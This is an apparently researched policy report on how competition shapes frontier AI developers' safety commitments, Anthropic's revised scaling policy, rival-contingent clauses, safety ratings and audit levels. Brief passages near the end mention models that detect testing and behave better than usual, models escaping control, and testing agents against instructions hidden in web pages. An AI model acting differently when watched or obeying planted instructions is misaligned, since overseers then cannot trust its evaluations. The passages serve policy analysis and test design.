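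If A can't see B's level, it has to estimate the probability p that B goes high. Going high is then worth 2 + 6p to A and going low is worth 5 + 2p, so A should go high only if p is above 75%. This threshold rises with the number of rivals. If A had five independent rivals, and just one of them going low had the same effect as B going low, each would have to be more than about 94% likely to go high.

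People disagree about floors partly because they disagree about which game developers are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to penalize developers that choose low. A penalty of more than 2 would make high the better choice against a rival that chose high, and a penalty of more than 3 would make it the better choice whatever the rival did. In the assurance game, developers mainly need proof of each other's level. Independent verifiers could provide that proof without setting the target, although a floor could still help an industry stuck at low by moving every developer at once.

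Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has offered some evidence that careful developers gain an advantage. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes his account of recruits who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. If he is right, a developer that sets a low target loses recruits, which moves the payoffs towards the assurance game. However, recruits can only reward practices they know about. thezvi also objects that Anthropic stays at the front of the race partly to set an example, which encourages its rivals to race too.

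A developer could easily be in both games at once, with different safeguards. Cutting corners on reliability gains it little, because customers notice and leave. For safeguards that mostly protect people other than its customers, such as those against biological weapons, the prisoner's dilemma seems more likely to apply.

### A race that only one developer wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and the winner takes the whole prize. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

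A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety level s. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − d, which would be worth almost s − d to it. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It will overtake if s − d is larger than s(1 − e), which means s is above d/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e without being overtaken.

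A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (enmity, e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same leader can choose 0.6, which lowers the chance to 40%. A larger lead also allows more safety, and a leader whose lead is at least as large as e can be completely safe.

More teams can increase the danger, because they tend to shrink the gap between the leader and its closest rival. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

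Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities increases the risk. If neither of the two teams in this example knew anyone's capability, including its own, both would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50% rather than 67%. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much safety it would have to give up to win. But in the assurance game, seeing a rival's *safety* level helps. Rules that make developers disclose their safeguards may therefore be a more reliable way to ease competitive pressure than rules that make them disclose their next model's capabilities.

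These percentages are not forecasts, because real developers sell similar AI systems at the same time, choose their safeguards repeatedly, and can achieve some safety by spending money instead of time. The model is most relevant if the first company to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals did.

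Anthropic had left itself an "escape clause" in a footnote, though, as GovAI researchers Williams and Freund point out in their commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it applied if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

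Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the language that implied a pause. Anthropic gave three reasons. Ambiguous test results had left it with a weak case for wider action. The political climate had turned against regulation and towards competitiveness and growth. And the safeguards it had planned for more capable models would be very hard for a company to achieve alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest edition found, has been in force since 8 July. It explains the change as a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

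Anthropic now publishes its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most for very capable models, such as one that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of such a model, and to share what it learns about the threat with policymakers. But it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-funded teams couldn't use or steal the model to do catastrophic harm. That would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop thieves backed by a state. Anthropic won't promise to meet this standard alone, so its self-chosen target is lower than the level it believes the industry needs.

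Anthropic thinks the best way to put the recommendations into practice is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. It wants to spare smaller developers unnecessary work and have countries align their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. It suggests that, in the meantime, auditors or standards bodies could review developers' arguments voluntarily. Anthropic, whose policy other developers copied, still favours setting goals for itself, but it doesn't expect self-selected targets to keep the industry's total risk low.

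### Promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains three competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises to meet a standard only if rivals are in a certain position.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
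| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but without necessarily delaying anything |

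Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is what a sensible player would do in the assurance game. Its promise to be careful when far ahead fits the race model, in which a large lead allows a developer to take more care. But the table leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, and Anthropic has promised no delay in that situation, which it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

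The two promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because AI is automating the research. Anthropic looks for roughly a doubling of the overall rate of progress, which is difficult to judge. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. That finding alone wouldn't show that progress had met the threshold, because version 3.4 doesn't count an acceleration that only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

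Anthropic also concedes that it will often know too little about competitors to tell which situation it is in, so the starting point matters. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. Without good information about competitors, Anthropic would therefore keep future safeguards lower under the new arrangement than under the old one. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

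Anthropic can do more than it promised, and in April it clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. If it goes ahead despite a high industry-wide risk, partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish how it compared itself with them and what it did to encourage regulation. If that comparison plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report. These rules make the decision more visible, but everyone who approves it belongs to Anthropic's own governance.

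### Other developers' clauses about rivals

Other developers besides Anthropic have allowed for their competitors' behaviour. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond competitors' models. The table compares the four most distinctive.

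| Framework | What triggers the clause | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own required safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | Adjust its recommended security level |
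| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe would happen even without Meta's model | Treat the model as below its critical threshold |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework attaches the most conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's system is as described, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

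These limits are useful, but under them the lowest level OpenAI may choose depends on its least careful rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. If OpenAI believed the other conditions were met, it could drop to 61% and still be more protective than the rival.

Meta's wording has a different weakness. Suppose two developers are about to release equally dangerous models. Each could reason that an attacker would use the other's model if its own were unavailable, and would still succeed, so neither model would count as critical. Both developers could then release their models while following the rule correctly.

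In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a sentence that had made its adoption of safety protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It kept the milder argument that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole field applies them.

### Does one developer's restraint lower total risk?

An example shows why these clauses can seem reasonable. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with an attack, and two developers offer equally capable models. Careful's safeguards stop 95% of attempts, while Careless's stop 50%. If all 100 people know this and can switch freely, they use Careless's model and 50 of them get help. Careful could weaken its safeguards to stop only 50% of attempts without increasing that number, and it might lose customers if it doesn't.

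Williams and colleagues accept the intuition but doubt that the conditions often hold. Some attackers won't know which model is weakest or will find it hard to switch. If 40 of the 100 stayed with Careful's model out of habit, its strong safeguards would keep the total at 32. Weakening those safeguards would raise the total to 50.

Two models can also be more useful to an attacker than one. Suppose everyone tried both models and the safeguards failed independently. About 53 people would then get help if Careful kept its standard, and 75 if it didn't. Williams and colleagues make the related point that an attacker might combine models with different strengths.

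Other harms grow with the number of people exposed. A chatbot that worsens its users' mental health or gives them bad medical advice still harms them even if a competitor's chatbot does the same. If Careful weakens its protection, its users face a new risk. Models that escape control are a similar case. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss of control, a second could double that probability, and escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

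A developer would need to know a great deal about its rivals to be sure that none of this applied. Yet when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it hadn't yet determined whether its own model had passed a threshold. Judging a rival's model is harder, because the rival may exaggerate its model's capabilities and keep some safeguards secret. Both would make the rival look more dangerous than it is, and a developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to believe the danger is real.

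Williams and colleagues also worry that standards would erode even if every developer judged its rivals perfectly. One careless company could prompt several others to lower their safeguards at once, or each developer could make small reductions that seemed justified, another route to the risk creep described earlier. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

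Courts might not accept the excuse either. A developer that adopted a safeguard and later dropped it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without that mine, but in some jurisdictions all five owners would be liable. If courts treated AI developers the same way, copying a careless rival would become less profitable, and the payoffs would move towards those of the assurance game.

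The argument about total risk is strongest for safeguards that protect only against well-informed attackers who can easily turn to another developer's model. Security against model theft by governments may qualify if a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal. The argument is a poor reason to relax protections for a developer's own users or measures that keep its own models under control.

### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

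Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, has defended it at length. He argues that persuading companies to pause on their own was never a main goal of these policies. He hoped for much the same things Anthropic has described, such as stronger safeguards and a model for later laws. In his view, a good target is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's push to stop people from extracting help with biological weapons from its models met that test, but protecting models against states didn't, because Anthropic might have had to stop developing AI for years to do it.

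An unachievable target can also distort how a company assesses risk. If Anthropic would have to stop work once it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't. Karnofsky would rather a company honestly report that a risk is high than talk itself into believing the risk is below the threshold. This is a serious objection to rigid self-selected targets, and also to rigid floors if the company does the measuring.

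Early results give his approach some support. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that on 6 October the company completed a goal set for January 2027. The goal was to have an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic had not threatened to stop anything if it failed. But it both set the goal and judged the result, and it had been moderately confident of success from the start.

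Karnofsky doubts that a unilateral pause by Anthropic would persuade anyone at present. He thinks it would make the company look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Such a company seems to prefer a race in which everyone is careless to mutual restraint that leaves it in second place. If so, neither promises nor proof of a rival's good behaviour would bring it to a high level of safety maturity. Only an outside body with the power to enforce a minimum could do that. Karnofsky agrees that safety can't be left up to the companies.

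His critics reply that Anthropic let people rely on a stronger promise than it was willing to keep. Some had understood the policy as the company binding itself, and they argue that a promise the company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome is only a statement of intent. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments for this reason, and they fault the company for not correcting that impression.

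Others question whether careful companies must keep up with careless ones. They say a company is careful because of what it does, so one that matches a reckless rival's pace may not stay careful for long. Williams and Freund think an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted others to act, while a published report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies a release would not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will copy Anthropic's weaker commitments but not its new reports. Even so, they became more positive about the change after studying it more closely, particularly because the new roadmap of safety goals and the risk reports make Anthropic more transparent and help make up for the lost promise to pause. They also prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They were less worried than others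 about losing the promise, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

They also argue, in a criticism that is difficult to answer, that if competition prevents one company from being safe enough alone, Anthropic should press hard for regulation of everyone. In March 2026 they thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument required. Anthropic's draft federal bill came later, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers it not clearly better than passing nothing because it would override so much state law. The same post relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the bill, including one about the abandoned commitments. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological questions very aggressively. thezvi agrees that these were sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced several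 of them.

Anthropic has since shown that it can hold back without a binding promise. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The Straits Times reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. If competition explains the difference, a developer near the front of the race can perhaps wait only a quarter as long as it thinks wise.

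## Can safety maturity be measured well enough to set a minimum?

An enforced minimum could bind even a developer that would rather race than show restraint. But to enforce it, someone has to determine which developers meet it. Several organisations already rate AI developers' safety, mainly to inform the public and put pressure on the weakest companies. A law needs more reliable measurements than a ranking does, because a developer that fell short might have to pay a fine or hold back a model, and its lawyers would question a failure based on a small difference in score, such as 0.59 against a minimum of 0.60.

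### Deciding what to score

The two main ratings of AI developers differ in scope. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), divides the subject into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers matters such as whistleblower protection, models' results on safety benchmarks, and plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

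Some of the institute's indicators would be out of place in a law. One records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another tracks the company's position on proposed regulation. Readers of a public ranking may well want to know these things, but a government shouldn't penalise companies for their political positions.

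Within each area, an index can score documents, practices or results. For incident response, these are the written procedure, what staff do when something goes wrong, and how quickly they contain the problem. Documents are the easiest to score because many of them are public. But scoring documents overrates a company that ignores its good policy and underrates one whose practices are better than its policy. Stelling and colleagues accept this limitation. They also give credit for having a capability threshold without judging whether it is too high to be useful.

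Governments have met the same problem in cybersecurity. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines a maturity model that assessors have used in more than 85 countries. A country can earn a good grade for public awareness by running a national campaign, even if it reaches few people. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but the paper describes a household in Amman where a domestic worker may not know that the living-room camera streams to somebody's phone, or whom to complain to if she finds out.

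Results are closest to what the public cares about, but the worst disasters are too rare to use as a measure. An index therefore has to use more frequent results, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks.

Someone then has to decide how much each area matters. Suppose a developer scores 0.9 for testing and 0.3 for security, and the pass mark is 0.6. The developer gets 0.7 and passes if testing carries two-thirds of the weight, but gets 0.5 and fails if security does. Nobody has enough data on AI disasters to calculate the right weights. Stelling and colleagues set theirs by judging how important each criterion is, while the Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide. An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), weights its seven criteria equally but says they are unlikely to be equally important.

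### Combining the scores

Suppose a developer scores 0.9 in five areas and 0.1 in the sixth, security against theft. The table shows its total under five rules.

| Rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.77 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the six scores and take the sixth root) | 0.62 |
| Half the average plus half the minimum | 0.43 |
| Bottleneck index (explained below) | 0.37 |
| Minimum | 0.10 |

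With no change in its safety, the developer passes under the first two rules if the pass mark is 0.6, and also under the third if the pass mark is lowered to 0.4.

The average is a compensatory score, meaning that strength in one area offsets weakness in another. That makes little sense here, because someone who steals the model can remove its safeguards no matter how well the developer tested it.

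The bottleneck index comes from Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, which deals with companies that run AI agents rather than companies that develop models. It grades four areas from 0 to 1: control of each agent, interactions between agents, human supervision, and the running of the whole fleet. The formula is

M = 0.6 × (lowest score) + 0.4 × (average score)

A company reaches level 1 when M is 0.25, level 2 at 0.5, level 3 at 0.75 and level 4 at 1. A company that entirely lacks one of the four areas can't score above 0.3, however good the others are.

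The formula also changes which improvements help a company most. In an example from Telukunta and colleagues, a company scores 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Its average is 0.56, but its index is only 0.375, which puts it at level 1. Raising the first score to 1 would increase the average by the same amount as raising the second to 0.5. However, raising the first score would lift the index only to 0.40, which is still level 1, while raising the second would lift it to 0.55, which is level 2.

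Telukunta and colleagues also considered the geometric mean, which they regard as the strictest version because a single zero makes the total zero. They scored 35 companies' publicly described uses of AI agents and found no evidence that any of them managed interactions between agents, so every total would have been zero and comparison would have been impossible. The geometric mean is much less strict when the weak score is low but not zero. In the six-area example, raising a developer's security score from 0 to 0.1 raises its total from 0 to 0.62.

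The 0.6 figure in the bottleneck index is also a judgement. Giving the lowest score heavy weight isn't always appropriate, because some safeguards can replace each other. For some criteria, Stelling and colleagues take the better of two scores when either approach would achieve the same objective. For example, a company can get full marks for rigorous testing whether it does the tests itself or hires outsiders.

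A legal minimum would be simpler if it didn't combine the areas. A law could require a score of at least 0.5 in each one. The developer in the example would then fail on security and know what to fix.

### Evidence, and what to do without it

An index also needs a rule for how much to trust each piece of evidence. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) has an unusually explicit one. This maturity model grades a single released version of an AI agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". Assessors rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether the agent can run forever without hitting a limit, then multiply each rating by a credit for the strength of the evidence.

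| Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.5 |
| Code or configuration | 0.7 (0.9 for a few capabilities) |
| The developer's own test runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| A published set of tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| Tests by the assessor or by an independent third party | 1 |

Credits alone can favour a safeguard with weaker evidence. A strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation earns 0.5 (the full rating times 0.5), while an adequate one that an assessor can see in the code earns 0.47 (two-thirds times 0.7). The model therefore includes conditions that a high total can't override. An agent can't get more than two stripes until test runs have demonstrated its main safety behaviours, and the seventh stripe requires independent testing.

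When the assessor can't tell whether an agent meets a condition, Naik and colleagues work out the level twice, once as though the agent had failed the condition and once ignoring it, and report both. For example, if an agent would otherwise earn two stripes but the assessor can't tell whether it reports its errors or hides them, its result is "1 stripe, with a range of 1 to 2". The lower figure is the main result because it is the level the evidence supports.

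A law would have to specify which end of the range to use. If regulators ignored whatever they couldn't check, a developer with poor security could improve its result by withholding its security records. In the six-area example, leaving out the sixth score would raise the average from 0.77 to 0.9. Counting missing evidence as a failure would give the developer a reason to share its records.

But missing evidence may be the assessor's fault. Naik and colleagues tried their maturity model on 30 public agents, using language models as judges, and couldn't determine the level of 12 because the judges hadn't seen the necessary files. A fair rule would count missing evidence as a failure only after the developer had had a chance to supply it.

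The trial also tested whether the verdicts were repeatable. When judges looked at the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when they saw a different selection of evidence. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about a developer because they had read different files, so a law would need to specify what every auditor must see. Naik and colleagues say that nobody has validated their levels and that regulators shouldn't use them to judge compliance.

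### What the ratings of AI developers found

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework didn't mention the subject, to 100%. Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two more checked it for consistency.

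The last column of the table applies the bottleneck formula to the published scores for the four areas. Stelling and colleagues did not calculate those values.

| Company | Overall score | Lowest of the four areas | Bottleneck formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 30.1% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 19.9% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 15.4% |
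| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 11.5% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 13.7% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 9.4% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 12.8% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% | 9.2% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 8.2% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 6.1% |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic under the bottleneck formula because OpenAI's scores are more even. Anthropic's lead in the original ranking depends on its high scores for governance and safeguards.

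Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard beyond current practice, so the median score of 18% doesn't mean that a typical company is 18% safe. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had already written for each criterion.

That figure varies by area, which matters for a legal minimum. A company that copied the best provisions would score 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Many companies could do much better just by naming who makes decisions and who checks them. On analysing risks, the same company would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

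The scores have some minor problems. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The study also assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and the company has since removed the language that implied a pause.

The Future of Life Institute took a broader approach in July 2026. It gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public sources and a survey of nine companies, five of which replied. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains, which the institute averaged on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

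| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not included | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03. Between the two editions, two experts left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use. Any of these changes could account for such a small difference. If four experts had graded each domain, lowering three of their 24 grades by one step would have been enough. A drop this small hardly matters in a public ranking, but it would matter a great deal if C+ were the legal minimum.

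The falls for xAI and DeepSeek are much larger and probably reflect real changes. But returning the survey is itself one of the indicators, and xAI didn't return it this time, while Meta did after not doing so in 2025. Meta's grade for sharing information rose from D- to D+, and xAI's fell from C to D.

Averaging can also hide a change for the worse. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though the same edition urged the company to reverse its retreat from a promise to pause.

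SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. A third rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they assessed only the companies' frameworks, and that Meta's commits it more firmly to modelling threats and monitoring released models. Google DeepMind's framework has more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other two ratings also count published safety research and reports on individual models.

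All three may be accurate, but the choice of which to write into law would largely determine which of the two companies passed. Indexes of countries' readiness for AI have a similar problem. Albayaydh and Flechais cite a comparison of seven of them, which found average correlations of only 33% to 47%.

The ratings agree more at the extremes. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, and both list Mistral as having no published safety framework. A minimum that caught only obvious omissions like that one would depend little on which rating was used.

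### How sure an auditor can be

Neither organisation could inspect the companies. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it can't grade companies' protections against model theft because they rarely disclose them. An auditor with access to confidential records could do better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit.

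| Level | Time and access | What it can miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a little confidential information | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
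| AAL-3 | Several years; access to everything relevant | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The later dates assumed that large investments would begin soon, and Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

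These levels measure confidence in a conclusion rather than safety. An AAL-3 audit could leave little doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor. Conversely, a "Level 3" rating for incident response is weak evidence if the auditor has only read the manual. A law therefore has to set one level for what the developer must do and another for how thoroughly somebody must check it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced aim for AAL-2 next. But AAL-1 would be too weak for a minimum maturity level, because process maturity depends on whether staff follow their procedures. AAL-2 auditors could check this because they compare stated policies with records and interviews. The largest developers could easily afford such an audit.

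### Security levels defined by the attacker

A developer could have highly mature security processes and still lose its model to a criminal gang. RAND's security levels avoid this problem by grading developers on which attackers they can stop. The five levels run from amateurs at level 1, through criminal gangs at level 3 and lower-priority state operations at level 4, to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Anthropic recommends level 4 for the whole industry once models become very capable.

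A minimum on this scale leaves the developer free to choose its methods. It also becomes more demanding without anyone rewriting it. If criminals acquire better hacking tools, last year's defences may no longer qualify for level 3.

It is hard to prove that a developer has reached a level. A regulator can hire skilled hackers to act like a criminal gang. If they steal the model, the developer has clearly failed, but if they don't, a more patient gang might still succeed. Nobody can realistically imitate an intelligence agency that can spend years on an attack and bribe the developer's staff, so at the upper levels an assessor has to check a list of recommended defences instead. The scale then loses part of its advantage, because the assessor is again grading what the developer does rather than which attackers it can stop.

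The top level couldn't be a legal minimum today. RAND found it out of reach, so requiring it would amount to banning the models the rule covered.

### Would developers game the score?

Once a company needs a minimum score to release a model, it has a strong reason to work on the score instead of on safety. The easiest way to raise the score is to rewrite documents. A company at SaferAI's median could copy its rivals' best clauses and triple its mark in a few weeks without changing what its engineers do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation.

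Penalties for broken promises would help, because a scoring system on its own gives companies a reason to promise too much. California's SB 53 includes such penalties, but on its own it gives companies a reason to promise less. Under both, a company that copied an impressive clause would gain points but risk a fine if it ignored the clause.

Defenders of required scores can answer more directly that the scores should be based on test results. Faking a good written procedure is easy, but it is much harder to fake a filter that stops attacks its developer has never seen. Naik and colleagues specify such tests for agents. To show that an agent resists instructions hidden in web pages or documents, an assessor must try at least twenty attacks that the developer hasn't seen, each at least five times, and the agent must never take a harmful action as a result. If the developer submits its own test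 records, the assessor reruns a random sample where possible. A developer that fabricated its records could still get up to four of the seven stripes.

A test of twenty attacks is too small to support a legal minimum for a serious risk. An agent that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, an assessor needs about 300 different attacks with no failures. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures assume that the test attacks resemble real ones, but real attackers look for weaknesses the tests did not cover.

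A developer can also train its model on any test it can see in advance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect them against gaming. That could make the law unpredictable, which was Ball's complaint about the government's informal testing in 2026. A regulator could avoid this by publishing the kinds of attack and the required success rate while keeping the individual attacks secret and replacing them regularly. Driving tests work in a similar way, since candidates know which skills the examiner will check but not which route they will drive.

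Secrecy won't help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. This is a serious problem for tests of whether a model would try to escape control, but less serious for measures that don't depend on the model's cooperation. For example, an auditor could stage an unannounced incident and time how long staff take to shut the model down.

### What a law could require now

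| Requirement | How to check it | Suitable for a legal minimum now? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific practices in one area, such as a company-wide incident procedure that staff follow | Records, interviews and surprise drills | Yes, with an audit at about AAL-2 |
| Results on things that can be tested often, such as the share of attacks a filter blocks | Hundreds or thousands of secret tests | Yes, if the regulator keeps renewing the tests |
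| Security against criminals | Hired attackers and a review of defences | Partly, because passing proves less than failing |
| An overall maturity score or letter grade | A rating agency or panel | No, because weights and combining rules can decide who passes |
| A maximum yearly chance of catastrophe | No reliable method yet | No |

The first two requirements work best together. A company could meet the first alone by following a useless procedure, and the second alone would encourage it to neglect whatever the tests didn't cover. A law could require both level 3 incident response and a maximum time for shutting down a model in a drill. Level 3 is a practical choice because an auditor can check whether teams share a procedure and follow it. Level 5 requires continuous improvement, and auditors could easily disagree about whether a company had improved enough.

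The public would most like a limit on the chance of catastrophe, but the companies' own estimates of that chance are still mostly expert guesses. A legislature could start by requiring each large developer to publish the highest probability it would accept and the reasoning behind its estimate. Nobody could yet verify that a developer had stayed under its limit, but people could at least compare the companies' limits.

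## What AI developers did with the targets they chose

Developers will keep choosing their own targets wherever a law can't yet set a minimum, so it matters how they have used that freedom since 2023.

A self-chosen target can fail because the developer sets it too low or misses it, or because it is too vague for anyone to tell whether either has happened. A target that is too low needs a higher minimum, and a developer that misses a sensible target needs closer inspection and perhaps a penalty. A vague target has to be rewritten before anyone can inspect it or raise it.

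### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to test their models, protect them from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well all sixteen had kept their commitments by the end of 2024.

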